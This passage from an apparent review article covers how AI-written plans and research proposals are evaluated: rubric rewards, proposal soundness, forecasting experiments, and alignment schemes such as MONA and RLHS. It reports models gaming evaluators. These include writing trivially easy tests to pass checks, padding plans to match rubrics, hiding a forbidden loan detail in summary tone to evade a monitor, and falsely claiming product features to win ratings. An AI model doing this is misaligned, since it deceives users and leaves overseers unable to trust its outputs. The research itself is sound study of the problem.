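| Correct with model checking, not counting unusable translations | 52.06% | 95.89% |
| Unusable translations | 34.61% | 6.87% |
| Correct when judging directly | 80.37% | 99.59% |

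GPT-5 with model checking was right about 89% of the time, counting unusable translations as failures. Asking GPT-5 for a direct judgement was more accurate and took a third as long. Ramani and colleagues defend the formal method because a direct judgement comes with no guarantee. But model checking's guarantee applies only to the translated model, and they found that GPT-5's translations sometimes passed the check without fully reflecting the plan.

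The test also made little use of model checking's main advantage, which is that it can search many possible runs for one that fails. Each plan had a fixed order, so one simulated run could have settled the question. A model checker is more useful when several agents work in parallel or a plan has branches. Even then, existing verified systems handle plans of only 5 to 30 actions, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026).

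### The model of the world

Simulation and model checking both replace the difficult judgement about the plan with one about the model of the world. Like the link check, they would miss that restoring the backup also restores the old password if nobody had listed that effect. The checker receives the same rules whether or not the effect is real, so it must give the same verdict either way, however fast the computer or thorough the search.

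Writing rules in the correct format is much easier than getting their meaning right. Dantas and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, a standard formal language for planning. Of the translations, 96.1% were well-formed, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best model trained specifically for the task reached 34.2%. Newer models probably do better, but a checker given a well-formed description of the wrong problem will still return a definite answer.

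TravelPlanner's database is also a model of the world, and it is inaccurate in places. Chaudhuri and colleagues point out that it lists New York accommodation under 312 different cities. An agent could choose one of these rooms, add its price correctly and satisfy every constraint, but the traveller would find no such room in that city.

A language model reading the plan directly can catch problems that the listed effects don't cover. For example, it may flag a step where a robot pours water into an upside-down glass, even if nobody wrote down that this is impossible. A reviewer could have a language model suggest missing preconditions and effects, have someone who knows the setting confirm them, and then simulate the plan with the longer list. Plans that failed in the past can also test the list. If the simulator passes one of them, either the model of the world is missing something or the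 person carrying out the plan did not follow it.

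## Scoring research plans with rubrics

A checker can simulate a plan only if it has rules for what each step does. Nobody has such rules for most research, because researchers run experiments to find out what will happen. Graders of research plans therefore often use a rubric, a list of criteria that they mark one at a time. Choosing the criteria is the hard part, and three teams have taken theirs from published papers.

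### From a published paper to a training reward

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, wanted to train a language model to write better research plans without running any experiments. They made the training material like this:

1. A language model reads a paper and picks out up to three new ideas. For each idea, it writes a research goal describing the problem the researchers faced, 15 rubric items, and a reference solution that summarises what the researchers did.
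2. A second model cuts the 15 items to 10 by removing weak or overlapping ones.
3. The second model scores the goals, rubrics and solutions, and keeps the best set from each paper.

There are 6,872 training goals from machine-learning papers, plus separate collections of goals from medical papers and from preprints in eight subjects. The model that writes the plans receives the goal but not the rubric.

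One goal is to develop an automatic way to improve the instructions that language models read before they use software tools. Some of its rubric items repeat requirements from the goal, such as full automation. Others add requirements that the goal doesn't mention, such as stopping the edits once successive versions of the instructions are nearly the same.

The grader, also a language model, sees the plan, the goal, the rubric and the reference solution. It lists the plan's weaknesses first, because the team found that smaller models were too lenient without this step. For each rubric item, it then finds the relevant part of the plan and checks it against seven general guidelines:

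- It covers everything the item asks for.
- It gives specific details of how to do it.
- It has no important flaw that the plan overlooks.
- It justifies its approach.
- It takes no more money or effort than necessary.
- It raises no ethical problems.
- It is consistent with the rest of the plan.

An item counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no violation. The marks then give a reward:

reward = satisfied items / all items − penalty

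The penalty is 1 if the plan is longer than 750 words or doesn't follow the required format, and 0 otherwise. A plan that satisfies six of ten items scores 0.6, or −0.4 if it is too long. Without a word limit, the model could raise its reward just by writing more, since a longer plan is likely to cover more items.

During training, the model writes eight plans for each goal, and training makes it more likely to write plans like the higher-scoring ones. The grader is a copy of the model from before training, so the method doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher.

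### What experts thought of the plans

Goel and colleagues had 25 machine-learning experts compare plans from the trained model, a version of the fairly small Qwen3-30B, with plans from the original. Three experts compared the plans for each of 100 goals, at 45 minutes per comparison, or 225 hours in all. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and rated its plans 7.89 out of 10 on average, against 7.31 for the original's.

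| Which plan is better on this criterion? | Trained model's share |
|---|---|
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
| Would probably lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Investigates the question more soundly | 72.5% |
| Is clearer to carry out | 43.7% |
| Is more feasible | 36.4% |

Training therefore made the plans more thorough but also more complicated.

The study provides much stronger evidence about the average plan than about any particular one. All three experts preferred the trained model's plan on 31 goals and the original model's on two. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of preferring the trained model's plan on every goal, the expected numbers would be about 34 and three. The experts therefore showed little sign of agreeing on which goals the trained model handled better.

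AI judges matched the experts only moderately. A majority vote of three models agreed with the experts' majority preference 69% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.30, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Of the individual models, GPT-5 did best, with a kappa of 0.44, and Claude Sonnet 4 was barely above chance, at 0.08. But experts don't agree closely with one another either. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts' scores for 50 research proposals correlated at 0.56, and the three best AI judges' scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.51 to 0.59.

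The experts were also much more lenient than the AI graders. They judged that the trained model's plans satisfied 79.8% of the rubric items, while the three AI graders gave the same model between 23% and 41% on the full set of machine-learning test goals. Despite instructions to be strict, the experts tended to pass an item if the plan addressed it at all. Rubric scores can therefore be compared fairly only between plans that the same grader marked.

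### Idea2Plan and PaperGym

Huang, Cucerzan and colleagues (2025), in *Idea2Plan*, tried to avoid penalising sound plans that differ from the published one. A language model extracts a reference plan from each paper, then writes yes/no questions about the design choices that any reasonable plan for the same idea should address. The questions are worded to allow alternatives. For example, one paper is about whether a chatbot still gives useful answers after someone has tricked it into ignoring its safety training. Its rubric includes questions about whether the plan defines a measure of usefulness, "such as" accuracy after a successful attack, and whether it cites a particular paper "or similar work".

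The questions fall into five sections, and the score is the average of the five section scores. A question in a four-question section therefore counts twice as much as one in an eight-question section. On 200 papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, GPT-5 scored 62.0%. Its lowest section score was 47.7%, on literature, compared with 70.9% on methods.

People agreed on these questions far more than on the quality of whole plans. Two annotators who marked 30 plans gave the same answer 88.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. The AI judge that Huang and colleagues chose for their main results was right on about 90% of questions. Both figures are probably this high because most of the questions ask whether something is in the plan, not whether it is free of flaws. The AI judges' mistakes were more often a wrong "yes" than a wrong "no". Some models scored higher when they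 could write longer plans, though GPT-5 stayed ahead even when its plans were shorter than its rivals'.

*PaperGym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. If a rubric item only restates the goal, a model can satisfy it by paraphrasing the goal. According to an AI judge, this was possible for 31% of the items in Goel and colleagues' machine-learning rubrics. Wang and colleagues wrote each question from a paper's aims and background but based the rubric mainly on the paper's method and experiments, which cut the figure to 3.7%.

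Each PaperGym plan faces ten specific criteria and seven general ones, which cover completeness, specificity, soundness and so on. The general criteria come from Goel and colleagues, but PaperGym applies them once to the whole plan, not to every item:

reward = 0.7 × share of specific criteria met + 0.3 × share of general criteria met

Two-stage training that used this reward in the second stage raised the average score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, on five benchmarks from 33.7 to 38.6. A separate test of the data compared plans from three versions of an even smaller model. Judges preferred the version trained on PaperGym 58.1% of the time, the one trained on a rival dataset 28.2%, and the untrained one 13.7%. AI models judged both tests, so these results are weaker evidence than Goel and colleagues' expert study.

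### A plan that satisfies every item

Suppose a team wants to know whether sending RillNet's forecasts to people's phones leads them to move their belongings before a flood. An AI system writes a research plan, and a grader scores it with a rubric based on an earlier study of storm warnings.

| Rubric item | Relevant part of the plan |
|---|---|
| Measures what people do, not what they intend | Record whether each household moved its belongings in time |
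| Includes a random control group | Send RillNet's warnings to a random half of the households |
| Justifies the sample size | Use 720 households, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% |
| Checks behaviour in person | Visit every home after the flood, at $50 a visit |
| States a budget | Spend no more than $20,000 |
| Protects the control group | Make sure every household still gets the official warnings |

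The plan satisfies all six items and scores 100%, but the team can't afford to carry it out. Visiting 720 homes would cost $36,000, and the budget covers only 400 visits. With that many, the chance of detecting the rise would fall to about 55%.

One more rubric item, "The budget covers a $50 visit to each of the 720 households," would catch the problem. The grader only has to multiply two numbers to see that the plan fails that item.

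Whoever wrote the original rubric could not have known to include this item, because the conflict comes from choices made in this plan. It depends on three of them together, the number of households, the cost per visit and the budget, and changing any one could remove it. The budget would cover 720 households at $25 a visit or 400 households at $50, and a budget of $40,000 would cover the current plan. Another plan might have enough money but end before the flood season. A plan with 20 choices has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three that could conflict, so listing every possible conflict in advance is not feasible. A reviewer has to read the plan, work out which choices depend on one another, and write items for those.

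A general guideline about consistency doesn't specify where the grader should look for conflicts. How the guideline enters the score also matters. If the grader noticed the problem, the plan could fail both the sample-size and budget items under Goel and colleagues' method, for a score of 4/6, or 67%. Under PaperGym's formula, a plan that failed only the consistency criterion would still score 0.7 + 0.3 × 6/7, or 96%.

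Graders do not reliably detect contradictions within a plan. One plan for improving tool instructions was described as needing no human annotation, but it relied on a program trained on human-annotated edits. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the contradiction and failed the plan on the item about full automation, while Claude Sonnet 4 passed it. Across machine-learning plans, pairs of these graders agreed less on consistency (kappa of 0.26 to 0.29) than on whether the plan covered everything an item asked for (0.57 to 0.59).

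### What the score measures

These rubrics mainly measure whether a plan contains the elements that a published paper had. This is reasonable, since the experts in Goel and colleagues' study rated 84% of the rubric items as necessary for a good plan and usually preferred the plans of the model trained on those items. Grading with rubrics is also cheap and repeatable. Huang and colleagues' judge cost about 10 cents per plan, and a rubric can be reused for any number of plans. Rubrics also work in fields such as medicine, where trying out a doubtful plan could hurt someone.

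But an item can require one particular solution when others would do. A plan to stop editing the tool instructions once models no longer got better at using the tools would also prevent endless editing, but it could fail the item about comparing successive versions. More seriously, as with the travel itineraries, a plan can pass every check and still be poor. The experts expected the trained model's plans to lead to better results, but nobody carried them out.

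The problem gets worse when the score is a reward, because training then favours whatever the grader scores highly. In Goel and colleagues' main training run, the marks from the model's own grader kept rising, but after about 120 steps those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger grader, stopped keeping pace. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have inflated the weaker grader's marks. The team used the version from step 100. Checking against a stronger grader is sensible, but the developers of the strongest model don't have one and, according to Goel and colleagues, would need human experts.

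Wang and colleagues saw a similar effect in a small model. After the first stage of training, in which the model learned from a copy of itself that could see the rubric, AI judges preferred its plans to the untrained model's 73.6% of the time. After the second stage, which used the rubric score as a reward, that share fell to 68.2%. The model's win rate on novelty rose from 63.2% to 80.0%, but its win rate on scientific soundness fell from 72.0% to 62.1%. The team attributes this partly to the model having learned to write longer, more complicated answers that matched more rubric items.

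### Models approve too many weak proposals

Developers could skip the rubric and ask a model whether a proposal is sound. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this on 1,099 proposals they reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference, leaving out the results. They labelled each proposal sound or weak based on the soundness scores that ICLR's reviewers had given the paper, and excluded papers with middling scores or too much disagreement. Twelve models then judged the proposals, first with a standard prompt and then with a strict one that told them to reject anything not clearly strong. The table shows the averages.

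| | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proposals approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Sound proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |

Neither prompt makes approval very informative. If half of all proposals were sound, then at these average rates an approved proposal would have a 55% chance of being sound with the standard prompt and a 65% chance with the strict one. With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4, which had been the best at rejecting weak proposals, rejected everything, while Claude Opus 4.6 became more accurate overall.

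The conference reviewers had seen the results, so some proposals may have received low scores for problems that appeared only later. To check this, Ho and colleagues had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results, with one researcher per proposal. Under the standard prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged weak. Giving an AI evaluator access to the literature did not remove the bias either.

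The models detected gross errors. When the team altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The excess approvals therefore seem to come from missing subtler flaws. Newer models may be better at detecting these, but larger models were not consistently better in the one model family where the team compared sizes.

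AI judges may favour plans written by AI. In *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II* (2026), human reviewers scored human and AI-written proposals for the same eight projects about equally. Claude Opus 4.8, however, gave the AI-written proposals an average of 4.47 and the human ones 3.59, and ChatGPT Pro 5.5's scores showed nearly the same gap. Neither judge favoured proposals from its own developer's models, so using a judge from a different company would not remove the bias.

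## Predicting how a plan will turn out

Anyone who approves a research plan is predicting, at least implicitly, that the work will be worth doing. The rubric studies could not test these predictions because nobody carried out the plans. Carrying out plans is slow and expensive, but it is the most direct way to learn how well graders can judge them in advance.

### What reviewers missed before execution

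In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) had 43 researchers carry out one idea each. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, had produced 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. All 43 ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models, for purposes such as reducing bias or improving factual accuracy. Expert reviewers had scored the ideas in an earlier study.

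Participants chose their preferred topics, and the team gave each of them a random idea on one of those topics without revealing its source. Participants could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. They spent an average of 103 hours on the work and submitted their code with a four-page paper. 58 expert reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects. The table shows average scores out of 10.

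| | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

The effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points for the AI ideas and 0.05 for the human ones, and the AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures. The team assigned the ideas at random, so the difference doesn't come from picking the highest-scoring ideas, whose scores would probably have dropped anyway because high scores are partly luck. Poor execution doesn't explain the difference either, since reviewers rated the two groups almost equally on code quality and on faithfulness to the original idea.

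This is good evidence that reviewers had overrated the AI ideas, but not that those ideas were worse than the human ones. When each project counts once, none of the differences after execution is significant. Some become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts separately, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

Before the ideas were executed, reviewers often scored them on the assumption that the method would work. Afterwards, nearly all of them considered the measured results. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers of the finished projects also criticized missing baselines, heavy computing requirements and methods that might not work in other settings, problems they had almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

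Reviewers could probably have spotted some of these problems in advance. For instance, they could have estimated from a method's description how much compute it would need, and a rubric item could have prompted them to do so. But even careful reading would not have shown whether a new prompt beats a simple one.

Six of the AI ideas, and none of the human ideas, included human evaluation that the participants replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. In one case, the planned ratings by native speakers had been a major reason for the idea's high excitement scores, and a reviewer of the finished project criticised the lack of these ratings. Excluding all six ideas did not change the main result.

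The early scores were also a poor guide to which ideas would do well, correlating only weakly with the later scores in most cases. For excitement about AI ideas, the correlation was moderately negative, so the ideas reviewers found more exciting beforehand tended to score lower afterwards. With 24 AI ideas and a few reviewers for each, that could be chance, and disagreement among reviewers would weaken any correlation. The study also covers only fairly cheap prompting ideas, and newer models may produce ideas that hold up better.

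### Current models forecasting their own experiments

*RTASTE* (Kanke, October 2026) tested six current models on much smaller experiments. Each model read seven recent language-processing papers and proposed five follow-up experiments per paper, once as a single researcher and once as a team of copies. One run failed at the start, which left 415 experiments. For each experiment, the agent named a statistic and a threshold and estimated the probability that the result would pass. It also ranked its five proposals for each paper. A separate AI model then attempted every experiment, whatever its rank, and 412 produced a result.

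Kanke scored the forecasts with the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the result passes the threshold and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the result passes and 0.49 if it fails. Always answering 50% scores 0.25.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
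|---|---|
| Base rate (how often results passed for the other six papers) | 0.240 |
| Fresh copy of the same model | 0.198 |
| The agent that designed the experiment | 0.192 |
| Average of the six models' forecasts | 0.179 |

The agents predicted results better than the base rate, but not measurably better than a fresh copy of the same model. The fresh copy saw only the paper and the descriptions of the five experiments, whereas the agent had also searched the literature and could read the paper's code. The study's design may partly explain this, because each description had to be complete enough for another model to carry out the experiment, so it probably contained most of what the agent knew. The result is still encouraging for reviewers, since an outsider with a full description seems able to forecast a small experiment about as well as its author.

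Averaging the six models' forecasts gave a lower score than the agents did, but GPT-6 Astra also scored 0.179 when it forecast everyone's experiments by itself. The average is useful mainly when you don't know in advance which model forecasts best.

The agents' rankings were less useful. Three AI auditors ranked the finished experiments by research value, and the agent's top-ranked experiment matched theirs 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick. But picking the experiment that the agent wrote down first did about as well. The top-ranked experiment was better by 3 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8 to 15). The agents tended to write down obvious experiments first and then rank their experiments in roughly the order they had written them. They also favoured experiments that were likely to pass their thresholds. Of the top-ranked experiments, 47% passed, compared with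 29% of the bottom-ranked ones.

Passing a threshold is a poor measure of whether an experiment was worth running. In four of the runs on one paper, AI agents tested the same hypothesis, and AI reviewers judged that all four results supported it. Three agents had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. The reviewers also found useful evidence in half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds, mostly against the hypothesis being tested.

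The quality judgements are the weakest part of the study, because models made all of them and there are no human judgements to compare them with. The auditors knew the results when they rated each experiment's value, and two of the three were also among the six models under test. They often disagreed about whether an experiment had followed its description. The forecasting results depend less on these judgements, since a program compared each result with its threshold. But an error in an experiment's code could still have produced the wrong result, and we may learn little about projects that take months from experiments that run for less than an hour.

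### Predicting scores and picking winners

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, asked models to predict exact scores instead of probabilities. Three models proposed and carried out 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks. The team asked for half of the changes to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted each new score from the task, the current program and its score, and the proposed code change.

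The table covers the 269 changes with usable results. R² is the share of variation that a straight line through the predicted and actual changes accounts for, from 0 (none) to 1 (all).

| Model | R² | Predicted the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% |

Under a simple statistical model, the idea with the highest predicted result gives √R² of the improvement over the average idea that the best idea would give. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.49, so its top choice would give √0.49, or 70%, of that improvement. A developer who can run only a few ideas would do much better choosing them by these predictions than at random. But accuracy varied widely between tasks. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on detecting toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

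All five models underestimated large changes. When a change was twice the typical size for its task, Opus 5.5 predicted only about 1.2 times the typical size (the slope of its predictions against the actual changes was 0.61). A forecaster with incomplete information ought to make moderate predictions, and these were, if anything, slightly too extreme. When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of a given size, the actual change averaged about 80% of that (R² divided by the slope, or 0.49/0.61), so its underestimates of large changes aren't a reason to scale its predictions up.

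The test was probably easier than forecasting ordinary research. The tasks came from old public competitions, so the models may already have known what works on them. The direction of a change's effect may also be easier to guess when half of the changes are meant to do harm.

Reviewers often need only to know which of two ideas is better. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained small models to make that choice. They collected 11,488 pairs of published ideas with known results on the same benchmark. A model saw each pair in both orders and got credit only if it chose correctly both times.

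| Model | Language-processing benchmarks | Benchmarks in other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 20.1% | 3.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to answer directly | 77.1% | 45.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained to reason first | 71.4% | 49.1% |
| GPT-5 | 61.1% | 46.0% |

Mule and colleagues give 25% as the chance level, because a model that guesses separately each time is right twice in a row a quarter of the time. But a model that guessed once per pair and repeated its answer would score 50%. Compared with that 50%, GPT-5 did only modestly better on language processing, and none of these models did better in other fields. The training clearly worked on the kind of benchmark it covered. It also carried over to 1,750 pairs that another team had collected, on which the version that reasons first scored 67.5%.

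### Dividing a forecast into parts

None of these three studies had a model forecast the parts of a plan separately and then combine the results. The closest test used a version of Mule and colleagues' model that first learned from examples in which GPT-5 compared two ideas criterion by criterion. That version was right on 68.9% of the language-processing pairs, and the version that answered directly was right on 77.1%. This is only weak evidence against dividing a forecast into parts, because the two versions were also trained differently and a list of criteria is not a set of separate forecasts.

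In principle, the method is simple. Suppose the trial of RillNet's phone warnings will succeed only if the river floods during the trial, the warnings arrive in time, and people respond strongly enough for the trial to detect. Then:

P(success) = P(flood) × P(timely warnings, given a flood) × P(detectable response, given both)

The forecast for each part should take the other parts into account. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a flood severe enough to matter, and a 50% chance of a detectable response if the warnings arrive in time. RillNet's warnings are timely 90% of the time overall but only 60% of the time in such floods. Someone who forecast each part separately might use the 90% and get 22.5%, but the right answer is 15%. Separability fails here as it did for the steps of a plan, but a forecaster can fix the problem by stating what each part assumes.

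Dividing a forecast also makes it easier to learn from the result. If the river never floods, the trial fails, but nobody learns whether the forecaster was right about how people respond to warnings. With separate forecasts, we can at least see which ones the trial tested.

### When the evaluation becomes the goal

Developers can use an evaluator to filter a planner's plans and also to train the planner, as Goel and colleagues did with rubric scores. The evaluator's mistakes matter more in training than in filtering.

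In 2022 Paul Christiano, co-author of *Debate update*, described a system that trains a planner and a supervisor together. People, with AI assistance, would judge how good the consequences of the planner's plans were and reward it accordingly. They would reward the supervisor for answering their questions accurately, so it would get no reward for making a bad plan look good. The planner and supervisor would be parts of the same model and learn from the same data.

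The planner could outgrow its supervisor. If the supervisor can judge consequences up to a day ahead and the planner learns to plan years ahead, the planner might propose something that looks fine for a day but turns out badly later. Christiano argues that whatever lets the planner see further should help the supervisor too, and that anyone who expects otherwise should explain how the planner would improve without the supervisor also improving. Christiano does think the scheme could fail in other ways, since the planner might rely on knowledge that never appears in the supervisor's answers, or might behave well during training only to pursue its own aims later.

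Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, raised a more basic objection the same year. Turner objects to building an agent whose own goal is to get high grades for its plans, but not to using grades during training. Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about doing whatever their mother would judge to be hard work. Unlike the first child, the second has a reason to look for ways to fool her.

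The argument depends on how many plans the agent considers. Suppose one plan in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score by exploiting a flaw in the evaluator. A planner that considers ten plans and picks the highest-scoring one has about a 0.1% chance of finding such a plan. If it considers 100,000 plans, the chance is more than 99.99%. The evaluator would therefore have to be right about almost every plan the agent could think of. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train an evaluator able to withstand a planner of similar intelligence, and proposed giving agents the right values directly.

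One reply is that giving an agent the right values is also a form of selection, and it can go wrong in the same way. If trainers mistakenly reward a few experiments that only look rigorous, the agent may come to value the appearance of rigour and pursue it just as hard. Trainers would still need good evaluation to notice this. Another reply is that the evaluator only has to be good enough that this particular agent cannot find its mistakes. And sometimes developers don't know what values they want an agent to have, and may just want it to do a limited piece of research in a way that people approve of.

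Turner responds to the comparison by arguing that the two kinds of agent treat errors differently. An agent that values good research, even imperfectly, has a reason to avoid being fooled, whereas an agent that wants high grades has a reason to look for the evaluator's errors. This difference matters if developers can choose which kind they get. But training can teach an agent to exploit an evaluator's mistakes whatever the agent wants. Goel and colleagues' model learned to do better by its own grader's standards than by a stronger grader's, and that result doesn't depend on the model having a goal of its own.

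### Approving one step at a time

One proposed remedy limits how far ahead training can look for a reward. It comes from a Google DeepMind team, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action at step i that maximises its total reward from then on:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA drops all the later rewards and adds an approval score:

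rᵢ + approvalᵢ

The approval score is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. The agent can still learn to take steps that help in the long run, but only if the overseer can see why they would.

This matters when an early step can corrupt the evaluation of a later one. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming task, then was rewarded for writing a program that passed them. It was also rewarded for writing valid and correct tests, but not for covering the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests so simple that a bad program could pass them. Its total reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA and the same rewards, the model earned a lower total reward but wrote better programs. The reward for the program did not count when the model was learning to write tests, so the model no longer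 gained by making them easy.

In another experiment, a model had to summarise loan applications without a detail it was not allowed to use, and then make decisions from the summaries alone. With ordinary training, it learned to hide the detail in the tone of the summaries, where a monitor did not catch it. With MONA, its decisions did not depend on the detail.

The approval must not depend on what happens after the step. Farquhar and colleagues tried calculating approval by having a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring the result, but the model learned to pass the hidden detail to the frozen copy. The overseer's foresight doesn't have to be excellent, though. In a simple grid world where an agent could block a camera to collect extra rewards, the team could still get good behaviour after adding a lot of noise to the approval scores, by adjusting how far ahead the agent looked.

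MONA does not address faults within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that recognises the expected tests and returns the right answers without solving the problem. The agent also won't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder. They see MONA as preparation for much more capable systems and do not recommend it for today's.

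MONA also answers only part of Turner's objection. With ten options at each of ten steps, there are 10 billion complete plans, but the agent chooses among only ten options at a time, so it has far fewer chances to find something the overseer overrates. But if a single step is writing a three-paragraph proposal, the number of options is practically unlimited and the objection applies again. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. For research ideas, Si and colleagues' results suggest that such a step may be quite small.

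### Showing evaluators the consequences first

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite approach in *RLHS*. They think the problem comes from asking people to rate advice before they know how it will turn out. The rating then depends on what the person expects to happen, so an AI assistant can raise it by making them too optimistic. In RLHS, a model simulates what the user does with the advice and what happens as a result, and the evaluator gives feedback only after seeing this. Even an inaccurate simulation gives the assistant no reason to mislead, as long as the assistant's claims don't affect the simulated outcome.

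The team's main test was a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products when the customer could not. Liang and colleagues measured how well each customer did:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product that lacks a required feature scores −1.
- Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Paying $500 when a suitable product costs $400 scores 0.8.

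They trained two versions of a small model, using an AI judge in place of human evaluators, and then tried both on 200 people.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after simulated consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the customer did (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
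| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two assistants about equally at first, although one left its customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example from a similar model, the version trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution, while the other correctly said that none of the televisions did.

Research plans would be much harder to simulate. The shopping simulation mostly had to work out whether a product had a certain feature, but a research simulation would have to predict the result of an experiment. Even Opus 5.5 accounted for only about half of the variation in Bansal and colleagues' fairly simple experiments. A simulation would also miss any effect that its model of the world leaves out, as the lists of effects did for the database plan. More importantly, the simulator has to read the plan, so the planner could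 learn to write plans that the simulator overrates. This is Turner's objection.

MONA and simulation address different faults. Suppose an AI system designs the trial of phone warnings and earns a reward if the trial finds a large effect. It might write a leading questionnaire that makes people exaggerate how much they moved. MONA would remove that incentive, because the reward for the questionnaire would depend only on an overseer's approval, not on the trial's result. But an overseer might also approve a well-written plan for a trial that ends before the flood season, and a simulation could reveal that problem.

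Developers can't simply combine RLHS with MONA. Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS and warn that feedback based on outcomes can bring back the multi-step tricks that MONA is supposed to prevent. They would rather keep the overseer's judgement independent of outcomes and deal with misleading single steps in other ways, such as giving the overseer better help.

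## Reviewing the whole with limited expert time

Someone who approves a paper or plan has to judge it as a whole, even if AI systems have checked every part. Few people are qualified to do this, so researchers have looked for ways to use these experts' time more efficiently.

| Method | What the reviewer receives | What is left to judge | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest-weakness critique | The work and the most serious objection to it | Whether the objection is right, and how much it matters | Tested, mostly on problems with known answers |
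| Compactification | A few new studies that condense many others | Whether those studies are sound, and what follows from them | Proposal |
| Comprehension audit | Answers from the people responsible | Whether they understand the work and, separately, whether it is right | Proposal |
| Research scored by benchmarks | Scores | Whether the benchmarks measure what matters | Tested in one large study |

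### Asking for the largest weakness

This method is a form of recursive reward modelling, which *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed for tasks that people struggle to evaluate. People first train an agent on a simple task by rating its work. That agent then helps them rate a second agent on a harder task, and so on. For example, the second agent might write a whole novel by itself, and the first might help people evaluate it in parts by summarising the plot and checking the grammar.

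Jan Leike, who helped develop the idea, has illustrated it with plans. One agent proposes a plan x, and another proposes its largest weakness, y. A person decides whether y is a real weakness and how serious it is, then accepts or rejects the plan. With yes/no verdicts, the first agent needs a plan that passes whatever the objection:

∃x ∀y φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is true if the plan passes once the person has considered y. The person considers only one objection, because a plan that passes despite its largest weakness should also pass despite smaller ones. But this fails if the critic misses the largest weakness, or if several small ones add up to a serious problem.

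In the trial of RillNet's phone warnings, a critic could point out that the planned home visits would cost more than the budget allows. The reviewer could confirm this at once, but would still have to judge whether the visits the team could afford would be enough.

*Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* describes an early test in which people found 50% more flaws with a model's help than without it, on a task that was not hard for them. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* provides more recent evidence, but with AI judges. A strong model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. In the comparison condition, the judge saw only the strong model's defence of its solution.

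The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It raised the judge's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, by 7 to 16 percentage points. Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single independent critique provided most of the benefit. In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising correct solutions. The judge also checked solutions much less often after receiving a critique, treating the critic's opinion as evidence.

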